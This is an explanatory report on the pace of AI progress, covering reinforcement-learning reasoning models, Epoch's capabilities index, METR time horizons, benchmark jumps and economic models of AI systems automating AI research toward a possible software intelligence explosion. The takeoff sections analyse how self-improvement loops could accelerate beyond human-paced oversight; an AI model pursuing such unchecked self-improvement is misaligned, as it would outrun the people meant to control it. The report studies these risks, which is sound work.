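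### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model and is then trained on problems. For each problem, it writes out its working and gives an answer, which a program scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts slightly more probable and those of failed attempts slightly less probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying examples.

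The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version of the method when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score for that problem and $s$ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the rare successes have the strongest effect. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

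Nobody has to write out solutions or judge individual steps. If the model succeeds more often when it rechecks a calculation or abandons a dead end, training makes those habits more common, and its working gets longer. DeepSeek reported that during training, a trial version of R1 went from solving about 16 per cent of the problems in an American school mathematics contest to solving over 70 per cent.

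Reasoning for longer takes more compute on each question, but it gives the model a chance to find its own mistakes. On fifty-step tasks, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right raises its success rate from 8 to 28 per cent if it corrects half of its errors. Developers can also run the model many times. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, and ten more raise this only to 99 per cent. The extra attempts help only if the right answer can be identified, which is easy for a program that comes with tests but hard for an essay.

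The compute that AI systems use while answering made a large difference on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20 per cent for about five years after the benchmark's release in 2019. The survey attributes the later rise to compute used while answering, not to larger models. OpenAI's o3 used about $4,500 of compute per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5 per cent of the puzzles for under $12 each. The cost fell largely because the system ran fewer attempts in parallel.

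### Old methods and a better starting point

Most of the techniques behind reasoning models already existed. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who had worked on back-propagation with Rumelhart and Hinton, published a rule for making a neural network's successful outputs more likely. AlphaGo Zero learned only from the results of its own games and searched ahead before every move. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. By then OpenAI was already training language models by reinforcement learning, though with scores based on human ratings.

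The new step was to combine these methods on a large scale, starting from a language model that could already solve some of the problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 per cent of batches of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in five attempts, 83 per cent of batches do. Ordinary language models had improved gradually, which may have made reinforcement learning worthwhile quite quickly, much as aircraft could suddenly set the Atlantic record once they had enough range.

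That explanation is plausible but untested. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, had their models write out reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. Nobody outside the companies can cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

Reinforcement learning draws heavily on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards and on mathematics that engineers developed for controlling machines. Mathematicians and programmers had written many of the problems, often for contests. Most of what AI researchers borrowed had been available for years, so it does not explain why reasoning models appeared in 2024.

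### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

Single benchmarks are poor evidence of a jump in general ability, because each covers a narrow range of difficulty and few models have been tested on the same ones. Epoch AI therefore combines more than fifty of them in its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together. A model scores high if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

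Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory, to compare people who had taken different tests. In a common version, which Epoch uses for a separate index of mathematics, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

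### The size of the jump in 2024

The best score on the index rose from 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 136.6 in September with o1-mini. It reached 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released the full o1. The size of the jump depends on the earlier rate of progress and on whether the full o1 counts as part of the same advance as o1-mini.

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Jump to o1-mini | Jump to o1 |
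|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |

Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. An earlier edition puts GPT-4 slightly lower, which raises the rate from 3.0 points a year to 3.3 and cuts the jump to o1-mini from 2.0 years to 1.7.

The line from GPT-4 probably makes the jump look too large. GPT-4 scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5, a model from a year earlier, so a line that begins there starts high and rises slowly. The estimate of 8.3 points a year uses models from December 2021 onwards and is the fairer baseline, although the early models' scores are very uncertain. The score of o1-mini is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives it a 90 per cent range of 133.0 to 138.0, and the lower end is close to the trend for ordinary language models at the time.

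All four figures in the table are far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity. OpenAI's lead was also brief. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, three points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks. Frequent releases account for some of this turnover, but a method that one company could keep to itself would have produced longer leads.

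### A change of rate

The more important change was that scores rose faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and the fit is best when the slope changes on 8 April 2024. Scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speed-up that Epoch rounds to 90 per cent. The 90 per cent range for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1.

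The chosen date is five months before the first reasoning models, possibly because the method required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September, lines that had to meet could only approximate the jump by steepening earlier. In their April 2026 report, Epoch's researchers also tried separate lines for models with and without reasoning, which allows both a jump and a change of rate. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results. The separate lines did best on three of four measures, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the data cannot show whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

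With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch puts the rate at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for record-setting models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the latest record, 162.5, in June, half a point from the fitted line. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year, the index would have reached that level in May 2028. The faster rate had therefore put the index nearly two years ahead, a larger gain than the September 2024 jump produced on the same baseline.

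Later models have stayed on the trend or moved above it. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name a score of 167, compared with the 165 predicted by the trend line. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, lists a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The trend line reaches about 168 by then, so the new record is roughly five months ahead of it and at the edge of Epoch's 90 per cent prediction range. The comparison is rough because Epoch has since refitted the index, and Globaia's score for GPT-4 is four points lower than the one Epoch gave in September.

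There is also evidence of a second speed-up, within Anthropic. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the present speed-up to AI systems that help with the research.

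When METR added models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the true ratio. Or the rivals' earlier models may have been better tuned to these benchmarks than to other work, in which case 1.4 is too low. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best model was about three points behind the record in October 2025, but tuning would also produce that gap.

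Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could suggest a one-time jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the pace of progress, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

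### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50 per cent. METR finds this length by fitting a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

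The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Someone who needs reliable work from the model would therefore see much less progress than the longer horizon suggests.

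The first reasoning models showed no jump on this measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview's was 22.2 minutes in September. If horizons had doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, the September figure would have been about 24.5 minutes. But OpenAI's o3 reached 91 minutes in April 2025, when on the same trend it would have been 50, so o3 was about six months ahead.

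METR's first report suggested that time horizons might have begun doubling faster in 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the later update. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), which used more models and longer tasks, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series from 2019. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The starting date makes a large difference, since a trend that begins in 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

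It is unknown whether this pace has continued since the spring of 2026. By April the best model had a horizon of about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks longer than a model's horizon to find the length at which the model fails half the time, and its current set has too few. A model that solves nearly all the longest tasks could therefore have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

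### Why single benchmarks jump

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than either of these measures. The index's formula shows how steady progress can produce such abrupt rises. The table uses two invented benchmarks, with difficulties of 125 and 155, and sets $a$ at 0.2 per point.

| Ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 1% |
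| 140 | 95% | 5% |
| 150 | 99% | 27% |
| 160 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 170 | 99.99% | 95% |

At 14 points a year, each row comes about nine months after the one before. Ability rises steadily, but the hard benchmark seems to show no progress at first and then a sudden breakthrough, while the easy one stops registering progress. A combined index draws on whichever benchmarks are neither trivial nor impossible for current models. It also reduces the effect of a company preparing its model for one test. A large jump in general ability would still show up in the index because it would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, but a sudden gain in one narrow skill might not, even if that skill mattered a great deal.

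The most striking recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small interactive games rather than static puzzles. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In February 2026 Vahdati and colleagues still described interactive learning as an unsolved problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best model score of 0.5 per cent in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

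This was very fast, but September's result was a small discontinuity at most. A straight line through the March and July scores reaches about 40 per cent by early September, so GPT-6 Astra was three or four months ahead of that trend. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, as they were for AlexNet. Over roughly the same six months, the record on Epoch's index rose from 158.6 to 167, only slightly faster than its usual rate.

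GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same day. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score, from its standard harness, to compare the model with others. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information the model retains during a long game. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than all the progress between July and September.

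Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, have risen almost as quickly. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest part, which contains research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) says that the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors may account for some of the earlier failures, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong.

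### Where the speed-up is weaker

The three measures on which Epoch found faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming. Answers in these subjects are easy to check, which makes the scores reliable. But it also makes these the easiest subjects in which to train models by reinforcement learning, so the scores are not representative of progress in other subjects. METR likewise limits its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

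Epoch's fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. A model gets only five attempts, without outside tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in the rate of progress.

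Other evidence on work that is harder to score points the same way. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game and concluded that AI systems struggle to improve at it through experience. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, interpreted the year's scores on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. General AI would have to do this kind of work too, so the index probably overstates how much progress toward it has sped up.

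Leaked test questions may also exaggerate progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data, so a model can score well partly from memory. The report also finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so Epoch has to keep adding new ones to its index. Whether the index rises by 14 points or 8 in a year therefore depends partly on how well Epoch matches the difficulty of the new tests to that of the old.

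## AI systems that do AI research

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI systems that help with the research. If this feedback is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even without a major breakthrough. The strength of the feedback depends largely on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### From Good's machine to a software explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, credits Ray Solomonoff with first discussing the hyperbolic growth that could result, in 1985. In hyperbolic growth, the growth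 rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow if each better design is much harder to find than the last. Economists already had a way to describe this problem. In a 1995 model by Charles Jones, the pace of invention depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. In 2023 Tom Davidson published one of the first formal models of AI takeoff, which centred on compute. He also described a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the hardware stays the same.

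Eth and Davidson (2025) develop that case for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask what would happen once AI could replace every researcher at a leading AI company who can work remotely. By software they mean everything except the hardware, including model designs, training methods and data. They argue that ordinary improvements, like those human researchers already make, could drive the loop in small steps that come closer and closer together.

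### How returns to research set the pace

The key quantity in these models is $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a developer gets from given hardware, and cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If $A$ is efficiency and $R$ is cumulative effort, then

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

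To double efficiency $A$, researchers must multiply total effort $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling requires 41 per cent more total effort if $r$ is 2, and 169 per cent more if $r$ is 0.7.

Now suppose that the hardware is fixed and AI does all the research. Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can do twice as much research a month. The next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, but the effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

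$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd | 22 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 29 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

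When $r$ is below 1, the AI researchers improve more slowly than ideas get harder to find, and progress slows down. When $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. With $r = 2$ and a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes $12/(1-0.707)$, or about 41 months.

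Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the series must end. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden therefore model both $r$ and the distance to the limits of software. If the limit were about a thousand times the starting efficiency, the case with $r = 2$ would reach it after ten doublings, in 40 months. Their model also includes an initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones.

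This initial speed-up matters even if progress later slows down. Suppose $r$ is only 0.7, but so many AI researchers start work that the first doubling takes one month instead of 12. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the first nine take less than a year each. Efficiency would rise about 500-fold in a little over three years, instead of nine years at the old pace. People living through this might not care that it falls outside the usual definition of an explosion because growth slows from the start.

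### Estimates of r

On a steady trend, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho's estimate that software efficiency triples each year. The number of staff at leading companies and the stock of AI chips have each also roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1, the boundary between progress slowing down and speeding up.

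The result depends heavily on the estimate used for software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several others, and the table shows the $r$ that each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Basic training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
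| Basic training, all models together | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The 2026 estimate is probably too high, because research effort has also grown faster lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts $r$ above 1. Their evidence includes image recognition, where the compute needed to run a program at a fixed standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. But they measured research effort by the number of researchers, which overestimates $r$ if the compute available for experiments was growing faster than the number of researchers. The evidence does not show whether $r$ is above or below 1, and values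 as far apart as 0.7 and 2 would lead to very different futures.

### Experiments need compute

All these estimates come from years when researchers had a growing number of chips, while a software explosion would have to run on a fixed number. Researchers test an idea by training models with it. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training that never reached a product. A million AI systems doing research would still have to share the same chips, and most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

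Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. They answer the objection that each new generation takes months to train by arguing that more efficient training can also be quicker. Their reply is weaker if the informative experiments are always the size of the largest models. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute in AI research, but the results were inconclusive.

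Gundlach's finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute raises a further difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula, in which $C$ is the ability of an AI system, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles the system's ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then invent algorithms that would be useless until somebody built more data centres. But people may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different ideas, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

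AI companies can also expand their hardware by spending the revenue from better models on more chips, which helps them build even better models. This wider loop is slower because it involves factories and power stations, and it is easier to obstruct. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others. If it does nine tenths of the work a hundred times as fast, the remaining tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets only about nine times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example from Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it.

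Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45 per cent. Making that process ten times cheaper again saves only another 4.5 per cent of the original total, because most of the remaining cost is in the other process. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI could improve the second process too.

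Developers have a strong incentive to automate the tasks that slow them down, and a ninefold speed-up would be enormous even if there were no further gains. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated that benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing a paper has a known right answer, unlike deciding which question deserves six months of work.

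AI might also improve quickly at mathematics, programming and optimising its own training, where results are easy to check, while remaining mediocre elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. It would count as an intelligence explosion within AI laboratories but might change the economy little. Progress could spread to other areas if, for example, the narrow system discovered how models could learn new tasks from very few examples.

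### Ideas that get harder to find

Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. This alone does not rule out an explosion, because $r$ already accounts for the rising difficulty. Even at $r = 2$, each doubling takes more work than the last. Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it grows faster than AI adds to the research effort.

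AI systems may face steeper diminishing returns in research than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks low apples quickly. Doubling the number of robots helps little if none can reach the higher branches. The fitted value of $r$ comes from human researchers, who could solve harder problems, so it may not apply to AI systems until they match people at the difficult parts of research.

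The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, allows a direct comparison between human and AI researchers. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of only about 4 per cent each. METR estimated that a gain of 1 per cent took a person roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. When METR set six AI models to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, they contributed little, because the record was already highly optimised and the easy gains had gone. Newer models may do better, but these were not yet taking over from people. The competition also shows that many small improvements can add up to a large one, which a gradual route to an intelligence explosion requires.

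### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from the companies that sell the systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. Over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

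凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI contribution, so the model was assessing its own work.

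The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may also look more sudden than it was, because the label "leads" applies only once Claude does most of a task. The index does not measure speed either. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster.

Other measurements point in the same direction, and the companies made most of them too.

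| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold increase from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which the model beat people | 50% for Claude models of 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of how much more productive AI made them | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
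| Daily spending on AI by the median researcher | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of the gain from AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |

Willison (2026), who reproduced the OpenAI spending chart, guessed that the steep rise in spending from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows that researchers use the tools, but not how much the tools speed up discovery. The figures for code have the same weakness, since programmers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

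Surveys of staff may mislead as well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of a risk report by Anthropic, warns that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. Naam observed that scores on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat, which also suggests that AI had improved less at research than at coding. The METR review also objects that Anthropic overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI does all the research. Someone waiting for the index to reach 100 per cent at AL5 could miss that acceleration and so have less warning.

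### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating if companies add no more people or chips. They measure the strength of the loop, here called $k$, by multiplying three numbers:

$$k = r \times u \times 6.5$$

Here $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when software efficiency grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Acceleration sustains itself if $k$ is above 1. With $r = 1$, that requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

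For a rough estimate of $u$, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. This is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which makes $k$ about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value could be lower.

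But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and AI has become more useful to researchers recently. If all the gain had come in the last eight points, the increase would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on $r$, and at $r = 2.1$ it would be only 7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out an explosion, and two of them write in a later note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Their result is better evidence that the loop was still fairly weak than that it will stay weak.

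*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size in the next development cycle. According to the paper, the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if the number never does. A large increase in spending, for instance, produces fast progress without any feedback from earlier improvements.

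The doubling of pace that METR found in its study of Anthropic may seem to contradict the value of 0.56, but feedback below the threshold can also double the pace. If one unit of progress leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to another 0.31, and so on, the total is

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.56} \approx 2.3$$

If the loop were that strong and the numbers of people and chips kept growing at their old rates, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its earlier pace. It would accelerate further only if the loop grew stronger. Both this figure and METR's estimate of about 1.9 are rough, so their similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows that a doubling of the pace isn't enough to prove that an explosion is under way.

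More worryingly, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The result surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed the level that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

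The evidence that Anthropic removed from the study included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the loop will fizzle out. METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agrees with many of the study's conclusions. He says METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

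Forecasts made before the study varied widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, for the chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The two questions differ, because such an AI might still meet diminishing returns and so not triple the growth rate.

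### After general AI

The DeepMind report on paths beyond general AI describes self-improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence, defined as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The other three are more compute, a new kind of AI design, and large groups of AI systems working together. Several of these routes could happen at once.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that chip performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in chips 2.5-fold and software efficiency threefold. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, which would amount to ten billion-fold in a decade if nothing slowed the growth. The researchers do not know whether abilities would grow in proportion or much more slowly. They also say that growth in finite systems usually meets friction and levels off in an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when that would happen for AI.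 They think society might face a series of large changes as AI speeds up one science after another, rather than the single step that the phrase "the arrival of general AI" suggests.

Physical technology would be a more informative measure for people outside the laboratories. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how many years' worth of human-paced progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' thinking. On the fast view, a software explosion produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while factories and machines hardly change, and that AI then makes centuries of technical progress in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain, so people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all of science. Cotra suspects that most people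 who worry little about AI expect neither and think automated research would only modestly speed up technology or keep it from slowing down.

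## What studies of science find about work across disciplines

Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, for people and AI systems alike. A field may be able to offset this by taking ideas, methods or people from other fields. Researchers looking for this effect in tens of millions of papers and patents have found that papers with unusual combinations of sources or topics tend to attract more citations, and that scientists who change disciplines often see their careers suffer. They know much less about whether exchange between disciplines speeds up discovery.

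### How exchange could speed discovery

One argument for exchange between disciplines is that it makes more combinations of methods possible. A field with 100 methods has 4,950 possible pairs, so two such fields that ignore each other have 9,900. If they start reading each other's work, they can also pair a method from one field with a method from the other, which adds 10,000 pairs. Most of the new pairs will be worthless, but hardly anyone has tried them, while people in each field have probably already tried the most promising pairs of their own methods.

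Outsiders may also bring a method that solves an old problem. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, mention the physicists who helped start molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists think about decisions. One explanation, which *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) reviews, is that outsiders don't feel bound by a field's conventions. Another, from Shi and Evans (2023) in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, is that a scientist has to know a field well to notice that a result is odd, but may need knowledge from outside the field to explain it.

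Some inventions need several parts that are of little use until the last one arrives. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on the design with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

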